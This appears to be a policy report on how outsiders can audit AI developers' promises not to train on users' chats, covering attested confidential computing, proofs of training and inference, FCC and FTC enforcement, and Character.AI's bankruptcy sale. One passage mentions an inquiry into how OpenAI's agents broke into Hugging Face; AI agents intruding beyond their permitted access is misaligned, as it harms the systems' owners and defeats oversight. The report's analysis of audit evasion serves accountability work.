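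Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that a user's data in the system is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". At launch, Google published hashes of the server software and let auditors it had approved see the programs and source code. It said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

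A WhatsApp user's phone verifies AMD's signature itself, whereas a user of Google's system relies on Google to check its own servers. That user's phone encrypts its data to a public key it already has, and an internal Google service holds the matching private key. The service decrypts data for a server only after another internal service has approved the server's attestation.

Google engaged the security consultancy NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewers worked largely from code, documents and demonstrations that Google provided. They lacked permission to look at the records directly, so they tested whether a crash would expose user data by watching over a shared screen as Google crashed three programs. Google told them that only those three programs processed raw user data, which they couldn't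 feasibly confirm. The review excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps.

They concluded that the design robustly limits the risk to user data unless "Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. This is good protection against a rogue administrator, but it is weaker than Google's promise. It doesn't cover the company itself deciding to use the data differently, which is the case an auditor of a developer's data use most needs to cover.

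Meta gives eligible researchers the programs that its servers run but keeps the models and their standing instructions private, although the log includes their hashes. NCC Group also reviewed the message summaries. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) write in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in software that isn't open source, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. Fastly runs a relay that hides the phone's internet address, so that Meta can't direct a chosen person to a compromised server. The reviewers found that Meta itself distributed the relay's encryption settings, which could have let it defeat that protection. Fastly now distributes them.

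| Review | Effort | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system, by Anderson and colleagues | 100 person-days | 11, none above medium risk | Google reported that it was working on them |
| Meta's message summaries, by Bakos Lang and colleagues | 115 person-days | 21 | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
| Meta's system, in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) | 12 weeks | 28, eight of high severity | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 minor ones left |

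The counts don't show which system is safer, since the reviews differed in scope and access.

WhatsApp users can also turn on a record of their own requests and export it. The record includes the data sent, the reply, the server's attestation and Cloudflare's signatures. An auditor could collect these records from volunteers and check whether every server had run software listed in the log, but Meta's own app produces the records.

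### What stays outside these systems

Some data leaves even a protected environment. If a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, the model may write a web search, which the server sends as readable text to Meta's ordinary systems and on to a search engine. Meta limits each prompt to five searches of up to 100 characters and doesn't attach the user's identity. But a search that short can still include health details, such as "itchy red rash on forearm after starting penicillin". The user can see the exact searches afterwards or turn the feature off.

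The systems also cover only certain products. Apple uses its system for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device. Google first used its system for Magic Cue suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and for summaries in the Recorder app, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. Meta uses Private Processing for some AI features in WhatsApp, and the app indicates when a request uses it.

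A company's privacy policy can reveal that a product doesn't keep user data inside a system that no employee can see into. Google has reviewers read some Gemini chats, so those chats can't be confined to such a system. The same reasoning applies to ordinary ChatGPT and Claude conversations, which their developers may read or use for training in the circumstances they list. The training opt-outs that most users rely on therefore apply to services without this protection.

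### Proving what a model was trained on

A developer could instead try to prove which data it used. It would begin with a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them. After training, it would publish a second commitment to the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Then it would produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done as stated without revealing its private inputs. The statement would be:

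weights = Train(dataset),

where the weights and the dataset match the two commitments, and "Train" is a training procedure that the developer has declared. With an additional proof that the dataset contained none of a user's chats, an auditor could confirm that the developer had not trained this model directly on them.

Such proofs exist for small models, but they are slow because they have to cover every step of training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image-recognition model with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, or more.

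Liang and colleagues made their proof practical by proving something different. "PoT" stands for "proof of training", but their method leaves out the training process and certifies how the finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses. The auditor and the developer first agree on what to measure, usually the model's loss. The developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. Finally, the developer proves that

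v = L(f(S)),

where S is the auditor's text, f is the committed model, L is the agreed measure and v is the reported result.

Producing a proof for a 512-token text takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check it in under half a second. The commitment takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer makes it only once per model. Liang and colleagues estimated the proving times by timing the main operations on synthetic numbers and adding up the times, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer.

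They warn against reading the certificate as "a broader guarantee about a model's safety, provenance, or fitness". A promise about training data is a claim about provenance. Many different datasets could have produced a model with a loss of 2.1 on some text.

The certificate could still help an auditor who has planted canaries, because a developer could prove the loss on each string without handing over the model. Each proof takes about 50 seconds for one of the smaller models, so 1,000 strings would take about 14 hours. The auditor would also need evidence that the model the developer committed to was the one it was offering to the public.

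### Proving that a service ran the promised model

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem. It aims to catch a provider that charges for one model while running a cheaper one, reduces arithmetic precision to save money, or bills for more tokens than it used.

The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and, after receiving the answers, asks the provider to prove a few of them. The provider commits to the scores that its model gave to the possible next tokens, then proves how far they are from the scores of a full-precision version of the promised model. An exact rerun wouldn't work as a test because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently each time, and a tiny difference can change the next word. Rounding changes the scores much less than substituting another model does.

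A modest number of checks is enough if the cheating is common. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test recognises only 1% of the dishonest answers. The chance of catching the provider at least once in N audited requests is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)ᴺ,

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 requests. Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1% in their prototype, so a large provider could afford to take part.

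But storing a prompt doesn't change the model's answer, so a provider could run the right model, bill for the right number of tokens, store every prompt and still pass every one of these tests, however many requests were audited. Guo and colleagues also assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer wouldn't save enough computing to be worthwhile. A developer might profit from secretly keeping far fewer conversations, such as the unpublished work of a few research groups.

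### Why a proof about one model leaves the others open

Suppose proofs of training required little computation, and a developer proved that it trained Model A on a dataset with no opted-out chats. That proof would be valid even if the developer had trained Model B on those chats the same week. The proof is only about Model A and its dataset, but the opt-out promise covers every model the developer trains, including experiments it never releases or mentions.

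Model A could even have learned from the chats indirectly, through training examples that Model B wrote. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove where each example came from and where the data behind it came from.

Proving that no copy exists is even harder. Copying data leaves the original unchanged, so no calculation on the original can reveal that a copy was made. A server could prove that it had overwritten a disk, but not that nobody had read the disk the day before. Committing to a dataset has the same limitation, because a developer can commit to one collection of chats and keep another.

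When the protection starts therefore matters more than how strong the later proof is. If the phone encrypts a chat so that only an attested program can read it, the developer never has an unprotected copy to keep. A developer that first collects readable chats in an ordinary database and later moves them into protected hardware can't offer the same assurance, however good the hardware is, because it could have kept a copy.

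It also helps if the server has no reason to store anything. Meta has the phone resend the earlier part of a conversation with each request, so the server doesn't need to store a chat history. Google describes a way to learn from users' data without reading it, in which open-source software processes individual records inside protected hardware and releases only anonymous statistics.

In principle, a developer could design training this way. The phone would encrypt each chat for a published training program, which would check whether the user had opted out before using the chat. If no other program could decrypt the chat, an auditor who had examined that program would know every model that could have learned directly from the chat. However, the published designs of the three systems cover answering requests, not training chatbots. The developer would also be unable to read chats to investigate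 abuse or fix faults, which is probably one reason the main chat services don't work like this.

Users would still have to trust the hardware. Anderson and colleagues point out that the chip has to process readable data, so whoever designs and builds it could add a hidden way to extract that data. Meta considers attacks that require collusion with its chip suppliers beyond what its system can defend against. In theory, a model could instead compute on encrypted data, or several companies could each process part of a request without seeing the whole. These methods can already handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

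The people who build the software could also show researchers harmless source code while the server runs a program built from different code. Reproducible builds prevent this by letting anyone compile the source and get exactly the same program, with the same hash. In 2025, Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended that Meta use reproducible builds and publish all the source code. Trail of Bits reported that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

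The operator keeps the machines in its own building. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, so Meta had to add controls on which processors the system would trust. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components in each of its own servers before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the servers arrive at the data centre. These measures make it more likely that someone would notice tampering, but Apple still chooses the observer.

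Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider set of tools for governing AI models in use. Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari reviewed, 15 already had some commercial technology behind them, but Ansari considered them ready only if the company running the model cooperated. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A private developer has fewer resources, and a system like Apple's would force a dishonest one to leave a log entry or subvert the hardware. Still, the evidence that these protections work is strongest against thieves and rogue employees and weakest against the company that designed the system.

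The company also writes the app that checks the server. An altered version could carry out the attestation correctly, send the message to the protected environment, and also send a copy elsewhere. Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed WhatsApp's code and confirmed that only the user could start a summary, but the source code isn't public and the app changes with every update. An auditor can look for a second copy by recording what the phone sends, but would have to repeat the test for each new version.

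## Who appoints the auditor and what follows from a finding

Before an auditor reads any logs or examines the server's software, a contract has usually settled who appoints the auditor, who pays for the work and who sees the result. Bad terms can make a competent audit almost useless to the people whose data is at stake.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

The audited company normally pays the auditor. Verizon hired Aegis, Facebook hired PwC, and publicly traded companies pay their financial auditors. The company's power to replace the auditor is a bigger problem than the fee, because an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to soften its findings. The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook let the company hire its own privacy assessor but gave the FTC the power to approve or remove that assessor.

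An audit's scope can determine its result in advance. If a developer lets an auditor examine only the database behind its chat app, the auditor can't report on a copy of the chats in an analytics system. A good contract lets the auditor follow the data into any system and list in the report each place where the developer refused access.

The company can fairly ask to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker from the published report, but a right to block the whole report would let it hide a failed audit. Suppose ten developers commission audits, four fail, and those four keep their reports private. The public sees six favourable audits and can't tell whether the other four companies failed or were never audited. At a minimum, the auditor should be free to publish the audit's scope and conclusion, and to disclose if the company ended the audit early.

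Legal privilege can keep a report even from a regulator. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. A company can have its lawyers commission an audit and then withhold the report, as AT&T and Sprint did with some of their reviews. But the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a regulator can still demand the logs the auditor read.

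Courts don't always accept a company's claim that a report is legally protected from disclosure. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had the security firm Mandiant investigate under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same work for business reasons anyway. An auditor who wants others to be able to use the findings should contract with the company, not its law firm.

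Staff also need to be able to answer an auditor's questions without risking their jobs. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company cited the manner of communication with METR, an outside evaluator, as the problem. To avoid such disputes, an auditor can have the company state in writing beforehand what staff may disclose and by what channel, and agree that they may talk to the auditor without a manager present.

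### The carriers' duty to their customers

The carriers faced penalties because federal law imposed duties on them, regardless of what their privacy policies promised. The opt-in consent rule is based on section 222 of the Communications Act, which also requires carriers to protect customers' information. Under the FCC's rules, they must take "reasonable measures" to discover and prevent attempts to get this information without authorisation.

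The FCC reads the consent requirement as having no exception for small failures, but for the duty to protect data it accepts that reasonable measures won't stop every attempt at unauthorised access. If someone gets the data without authorisation, the carrier first has to produce evidence of its safeguards, and the FCC then has to show that they were unreasonable. A carrier that kept no record of its checks would therefore be at a disadvantage.

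Verizon could not escape these duties by leaving consent to other companies. Section 217 of the Act treats the failures of anyone acting for a carrier as the carrier's own, so if the aggregators and location service providers were acting for Verizon, their failures to get consent were Verizon's. The FCC concluded from the facts that they were acting for themselves, which meant that Verizon had given outsiders access to its customers' locations without getting the consent that section 222 required.

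The FCC fined Verizon because, after the newspaper report, it kept the programme running for months without reasonable safeguards. It only admonished the company for the locations that Securus obtained for Sheriff Hutcheson, because the time limit for a penalty had passed. This makes the case less harsh than it might look, since the FCC fined Verizon for how it responded to a known failure rather than for being deceived.

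### Counting violations by recipient

To set the fine, the FCC had to decide how many violations there had been. Verizon argued that there was at most one, because it either took reasonable measures for the programme or didn't. The law capped the penalty for a single continuing violation at $2,048,915.

The FCC instead counted each company that still had access as a separate violation, on the ground that each had its own chain of contracts and its own approved use. It counted 65, apparently leaving out Securus and 3Cinteractive, which Verizon had cut off the day after the newspaper report. It allowed Verizon 30 days to act, then charged $40,000 for the first day of each violation and $2,500 for every later day. For a company that kept its access until 30 November 2018, the calculation was

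$40,000 + 173 × $2,500 = $472,500.

The FCC then added 50%, partly because it considered Verizon's conduct egregious, which brought the charge to $708,750 per company. When Verizon showed that two companies on its own list had received approval but never connected to the system, the FCC removed the charges for both, which reduced the fine by $1,417,500, from $48,318,750 to $46,901,250.

Verizon also pointed out that several companies had stopped requesting locations before it cut them off. The FCC refused to reduce the fine for those companies because it counted each company's ability to get locations, not its actual requests. A company that made no requests all summer therefore added as much to the fine as one that made thousands. The amount also didn't depend on whether Hutcheson had located 11 Verizon customers or 20.

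The FCC could have counted customers instead of the companies that received their data. In an earlier case against TerraCom, it had treated each exposed customer document as a violation and estimated that there were more than 300,000. Verizon had tens of millions of customers, so the same approach would have produced a far larger penalty. Counting companies was simpler because the FCC needed only an accurate list of them and the dates of their access, not the number of people located without consent.

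### From the fines to the Supreme Court

In February 2020 the FCC proposed fining the four carriers a total of just over $200 million. It did not issue the final orders until April 2024, when the fines came to about $196 million. The commissioners approved Verizon's fine by three votes to two, and one of the dissenters, Brendan Carr, later became the FCC's chairman.

The carriers paid and appealed, arguing among other things that the FCC had violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. The FCC had investigated them, found the facts and set the penalty without a jury. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit agreed with the carriers' argument and struck down AT&T's fine. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld Verizon's, and the D.C. Circuit likewise upheld those of T-Mobile and Sprint, which had merged.

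On 4 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the FCC in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The FCC's orders had told the carriers that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, but according to Chief Justice Roberts, they never had to pay. The FCC can't seize a company's assets, charge interest on an unpaid fine or hold non-payment against the company in its other proceedings. If the company does nothing, the Justice Department may sue to collect within five years but doesn't have to.

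If the Justice Department does sue, the jury decides the facts afresh and the court reconsiders the law, "as if the Commission never found any facts at all." The FCC's earlier process doesn't take away the company's right to a jury, because the company can insist on one before anyone forces it to pay. Two years before, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court had ruled against the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could collect its penalties, for example by garnishing wages, without a jury trial on whether the person had broken the law.

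One precedent Roberts relied on was a 1920 case in which the Court allowed a trial judge to appoint an auditor to report on a dispute about coal deliveries, because the jury still had the final say. The auditor's report counted as initial evidence that the other side would have to rebut, a status the FCC's findings don't have in a collection trial.

Justice Thomas agreed that the carriers had a right to a jury but dissented because the Court gave them no relief. The carriers had paid under protest, believing they had to, and he pointed out that no carrier had ever received a jury trial in a collection suit. The majority expressed no view on whether the orders had misled the carriers into paying or whether they could get refunds.

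| Carrier | Fine in 2024 | Appeals court in 2025 | Attempt to get the money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | $80 million | Upheld | Refused on 7 December 2026, together with Sprint's |
| Sprint | $12 million | Upheld | Refused with T-Mobile's |
| AT&T | $57 million | Struck down, then reversed by the Supreme Court | Argument due on 2 February 2027 |
| Verizon | $47 million | Upheld | Refused on 17 August 2026 |

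The carriers have since been trying to recover their fines. *Verizon cannot claw back its $47mn location data fine* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the Supreme Court declined to amend its ruling to let an appeals court consider a refund for Verizon. AT&T can still seek one because its case went back to the Fifth Circuit. T-Mobile asked the Court to alter the ruling or review parts of the case again. The FCC opposed this in late September (Neenan, 2026, *FCC to Supreme Court*), and the Court denied T-Mobile's request on 7 December (Neenan, 2026, *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund*).

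No jury has therefore considered whether the carriers' safeguards were reasonable, although the Supreme Court says a company can demand a jury trial. The findings about Aegis, Securus and the consent records are still the FCC's own. There is good reason to believe most of them, because they rest on a detailed record, much of which the carriers supplied.

The ruling could make future fines harder to collect. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that companies may now be more willing to refuse payment, and that the Justice Department might decline to sue even where the FCC has found a violation. But a trial is expensive and public, so some companies will still prefer to pay. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises such companies, argues in *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* that the FCC keeps considerable practical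 leverage because it can put a company through lengthy proceedings.

The firm also advises clients to preserve evidence broadly, since a jury may look at issues that the regulator ignored. An auditor should do the same. Jurors may have to judge a finding years later, after the systems have changed and the engineers have left, so original logs with recorded hashes will be much more useful than a summary of them. The auditor should also expect to testify, because the other side will want to question whoever made the finding.

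### The law on AI developers' promises

In the United States, the main law covering an AI developer's privacy promises is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. The FTC has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a developer promises not to train on opted-out chats but a programming error causes one of its programs to ignore the setting, the promise can still be deceptive.

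Deception law depends on what the company said, so a precise promise exposes a developer to more risk than a vague one. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 came after the FTC alleged that the company had violated its 2012 order.

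The FTC can also require a company to delete what it built from the data. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the deactivated users' photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads.

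No FTC order appears to have required the deletion of a large chatbot model. Such an order would cost the developer far more than Everalbum's did. It would also be hard to carry out without good data lineage, since the developer would have to identify every model developed using the chats. A developer with poor records might be unable to comply, or could claim that few models were affected, so the order would also need to require an outside check of the records.

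Changing a policy can also be deceptive. In February 2024 the FTC's staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data they already held could break the law. An auditor's dated copies of each policy would be useful evidence in such a case.

Private lawsuits have produced mixed results. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had disclosed private messages to train AI models. The customer dropped the case within two weeks, after LinkedIn showed the customer's lawyers evidence that it had not used private messages for training. The lawyers had a strong incentive to find flaws in that evidence, so the withdrawal counts in LinkedIn's favour. But the public did not see the evidence, so other users can't check it.

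In a case about Google's AI tools for call centres, people who had phoned companies including Verizon alleged that Google had listened in without their consent. A federal judge in California let the case proceed in February 2025. She reasoned that, under the state's wiretapping law, it was enough at that stage that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models, and the callers didn't have to show that it had done so. Other judges have read the law more narrowly. Where this reading applies, it matters whether a company is capable of using the calls, and an auditor can establish that from contracts and access rights without finding any calls in a training set.

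Europe's GDPR requires more of the developer from the start. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data and must be able to show that it complies. Regulators can conduct their own audits and demand access to premises and equipment, the kind of access that OpenAI refused to Canada's regulators. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, advised that they could order a developer to delete a model it had trained unlawfully on personal data.

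Regulators have also acted before use of the data could spread. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over X's use of European users' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between early May and 1 August. This was quicker than investigating for years and then fining the company, but somebody still has to check that X has stopped.

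### Whether new audit and disclosure rules cover data use

California's audit rules under its privacy law took effect in January 2026. They require annual cybersecurity audits of businesses whose handling of personal data poses significant risks, and the largest must complete their first reports by April 2028. The auditor can be an employee but must be independent of the security programme, and no finding may rely primarily on management's statements. That is a better standard of evidence than PwC met at Facebook. But the audits cover only security, so they would check whether a thief could steal chats, not whether an AI developer trained on chats it had promised to leave out.

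Since January 2026, California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. A "yes" doesn't show whether that information came from chats or from public web pages, and the law doesn't require an outside auditor to check the answer.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using an official template. They must state whether they trained the model on data from users' interactions with it, and whether they used data from their other services. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. If a developer answers "no" for a named model, a single training record could prove the answer false. A "yes" doesn't show whether the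 developer honored opt-outs, because the template doesn't require developers to report whether each user allowed the use of their data.

The newest audit laws concern AI safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and bans materially false statements about those risks and how the developer manages them. The ban doesn't cover false statements about training on chats. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but an engineer who found that a program ignored opt-outs would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

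New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027, similarly requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor checking a developer's safety framework would have no reason to test a training opt-out unless the developer had included it in the framework.

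The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore choose auditors before those standards exist, and it isn't yet clear whether the standards will include promises about users' data.

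| Rule | Who checks | What it could show about training on chats |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy audits | An internal or external auditor | Whether the chats are secure from outsiders |
| California's AB 2013 | The developer describes its own data | Whether training data includes personal information |
| EU training-data summary | The developer answers, and the European Commission can enforce | Whether a model used data from user interactions |
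| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer publishes its own safety framework | Nothing directly |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor each year | Nothing, unless the framework includes it |
| White House accord | An outside auditor that the company hires | Undecided until the standards appear |

None of these rules requires an independent auditor to test a developer's promise about training on users' conversations. This gap would be fairly easy to close, because Illinois already requires an independent auditor and the EU already asks roughly the right question.

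### What happens to a promise when the company is sold

A privacy promise may not outlast the company that made it, even if the company has kept it. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and then put its business up for auction, including the users' chats. Its privacy policy had included the statement "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

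The sale covers more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The chats include conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The sale also includes users' profiles, IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. A buyer would learn far more about these people than any aggregator learned from a phone's location.

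Under American bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal data, a sale of that data generally has to follow the policy, or a privacy ombudsman must review the sale before the judge can approve it. The first dispute was therefore about what the policy meant. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its policy already allowed the transfer. Companies often promise not to sell personal data but reserve the right, in another paragraph, to pass it on with the whole business, so a user who reads only the promise will probably think the data can't be transferred.

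The Justice Department's bankruptcy official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for an ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. By the end of November the court had ordered one, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale form included none of the nine conditions on user data that the states had requested. The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI selected it, and the company later disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it. Smirks and Pangs first offered $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further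 consent*, reports that the deal needed a court order transferring the chats without asking users again, and that the promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed.

Constantin reports that forty-two attorneys general objected, warning that the old privacy policy would not bind the buyer, which could also refuse users' deletion requests. The data flow would involve the same subject and information, but the recipient would change and the old conditions would no longer apply. A September audit that found every deletion request handled on time would be no evidence of what the new owner would do in January.

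A privacy policy can be written so that it still applies after the company is sold. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, and the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that every version of the company's privacy statement since 2007 had warned customers that their data might be sold with the business. The same statements had said that their requirements would apply to the buyer, a condition that a court could enforce.

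Smirks and Pangs won the Character.AI auction with a bid of more than $32 million for the consumer platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Colin Adams, the company's chief executive, says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform will keep running under an owner committed to its safety standards.

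A commitment that general is hard to audit, but the court's sale order could set narrower terms, such as leaving out minors' accounts and chats. An auditor could then compare the list of minors' accounts with the files the buyer receives, and check backups and error logs for copies. The auditor would also need to check the age data, since a child who gave an adult's birthday would be missing from the list. The models are harder to deal with, because if Character.AI trained them on minors' chats, the buyer will get whatever the models learned, even if it never receives the chats.

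The auditor would have to do this work before the sale closes, while the seller's staff and systems are still in place. In early December the sale still needed the court's approval, and the judge could include in the order the buyer's duties to users, such as an audit of the transfer.

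## Where the comparison between carriers and AI developers holds and where it fails

Suppose an AI developer promises not to train on the conversations of users who have opted out, with one exception. If an automated filter flags a chat as possibly dangerous, the safety team may use it to train a classifier, a small model that scores messages for danger. The developer calls this use "safety review".

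In this invented case, the filter releases 200,000 chats to the safety team in a month, and 40 training jobs read them. Thirty-six of the jobs train the classifier. An engineer on another team runs the other four because flagged chats turned out to be useful for training the next chatbot. The engineer started from a copy of the safety team's configuration file, and the copy still has the "safety review" label. An auditor then compares the jobs with the approvals.

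| What the jobs trained | Jobs | Label | Approval found | Within the approved use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 36 | Safety review | 36 | 36 |
| Next chatbot | 4 | Safety review | 4 | 0 |

The auditor matches all 40 jobs and reports no fault. Securus got past Verizon's audit in much the same way, by sending requests for a hidden service under the profile of its approved one. The FCC compared that to "pretexting", posing as a customer to get the customer's data. The audit of the 40 jobs failed even though the engineer didn't mean to deceive anyone.

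To catch the four jobs, the auditor has to look at what each one produced. Every training job saves a set of weights, and the auditor can easily tell whether they belong to a model that gives a score or one that writes sentences. An even better method would be to start from the finished chatbot and list every job that contributed to its weights and every file those jobs read. That list would include the flagged chats, whatever the label. If the engineer had first used a model to rewrite the chats as practice examples, the auditor would have to trace the rewritten file back to the original chats.

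Adding up computing time, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls "compute accounting", wouldn't help, because the total would include the four jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. The engineer's jobs were declared, but under the wrong purpose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a check that comes closer, which is to match every publicly available model to a reported training run. That would lead the auditor from the chatbot to a run labelled "safety review", but only after the developer had released the chatbot.

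### Weaknesses the two industries share

The FCC found that Verizon enforced its safeguards mainly by analysing "unverified vendor-created consent records". An AI developer's staff likewise write the labels on training jobs, the approvals and most of the logs. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes how air accident investigators compare what pilots said with what the aircraft's recorders captured. The equivalent for a training job is to compare its label with the storage system's log of the files it opened. The parallel is imperfect because the developer's own engineers run the storage system.

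Approved uses of data can also change over time. The wording of Anthropic's exception for flagged chats, for example, has varied. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows these chats to be used for "training models for use by our Safeguards team". An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* also mentioned "internal generative models". ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's policy that includes using flagged chats to "advance AI safety research".

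If the invented developer had used the first wording, the engineer's four jobs would have broken its promise. Under the second, an unreleased chatbot might count as an internal generative model. Under the third, the engineer could argue that teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety research. An auditor would therefore have to settle which wording applied before judging whether a job broke the promise. None of this is evidence that Anthropic trains its chatbots this way.

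Securus had to hide its new use from the carriers, but an AI developer approves its own uses and can change the rules openly. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded one large change. Anthropic had trained on chats only if users opted in, and in August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven sets of changes between December 2024 and July 2026. One set moved the effective date of the new training terms from 28 September to 8 October 2025, so an auditor examining a training job from 1 October would need to know which terms each user was under.

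Audit rights may exist only on paper in either industry. Verizon could end an aggregator's contract for any material breach, and Sprint could inspect the aggregators' books every year, but neither power exposed Securus. Outsiders examining AI developers have had narrow rights. In the inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor who is refused access without good reason draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, which would give the company something to lose by refusing.

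### What is harder to check at an AI developer

| | A carrier's location lookup | An AI developer's training run |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | One company receives one person's position | Many people's chats change one set of weights |
| What the auditor usually knows | That the carrier released the location | That the user opted out |
| What is in doubt | Whether the customer agreed | Whether the developer used the chat |
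| Who outside might notice | The buyer or the person located | Usually nobody |
| How to stop it | Cut off the recipient | Retrain or withdraw the model |

A location lookup has a time and a recipient. Training is more diffuse because the software adjusts the weights using a batch of texts at once. In its simplest form, each step is

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B,

where B is the number of texts in the batch, η sets the size of the step, and g₁ is the gradient for the first text, the direction that would increase the model's loss on that text fastest. In a batch of 1,000, one chat contributes a thousandth of the average, and every later step starts from the weights it helped to change. Nobody can point to the part of the finished model that came from that chat.

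This would make a penalty hard to set. The FCC counted the companies that had access to locations. In the invented case, a regulator could count one chatbot, four jobs or 200,000 chats, and the fine could vary enormously depending on which it chose.

Misuse of location data came to light partly because outsiders encountered it. Joseph Cox could pay a bounty hunter for a location, and a tip from outside the company exposed LocateUrCell. The engineer's jobs have no buyer, and the chatbot's users can't connect its replies to anyone's flagged chats, so only colleagues are likely to notice. Brundage and colleagues accordingly include protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers among the safeguards against companies that withhold information from auditors.

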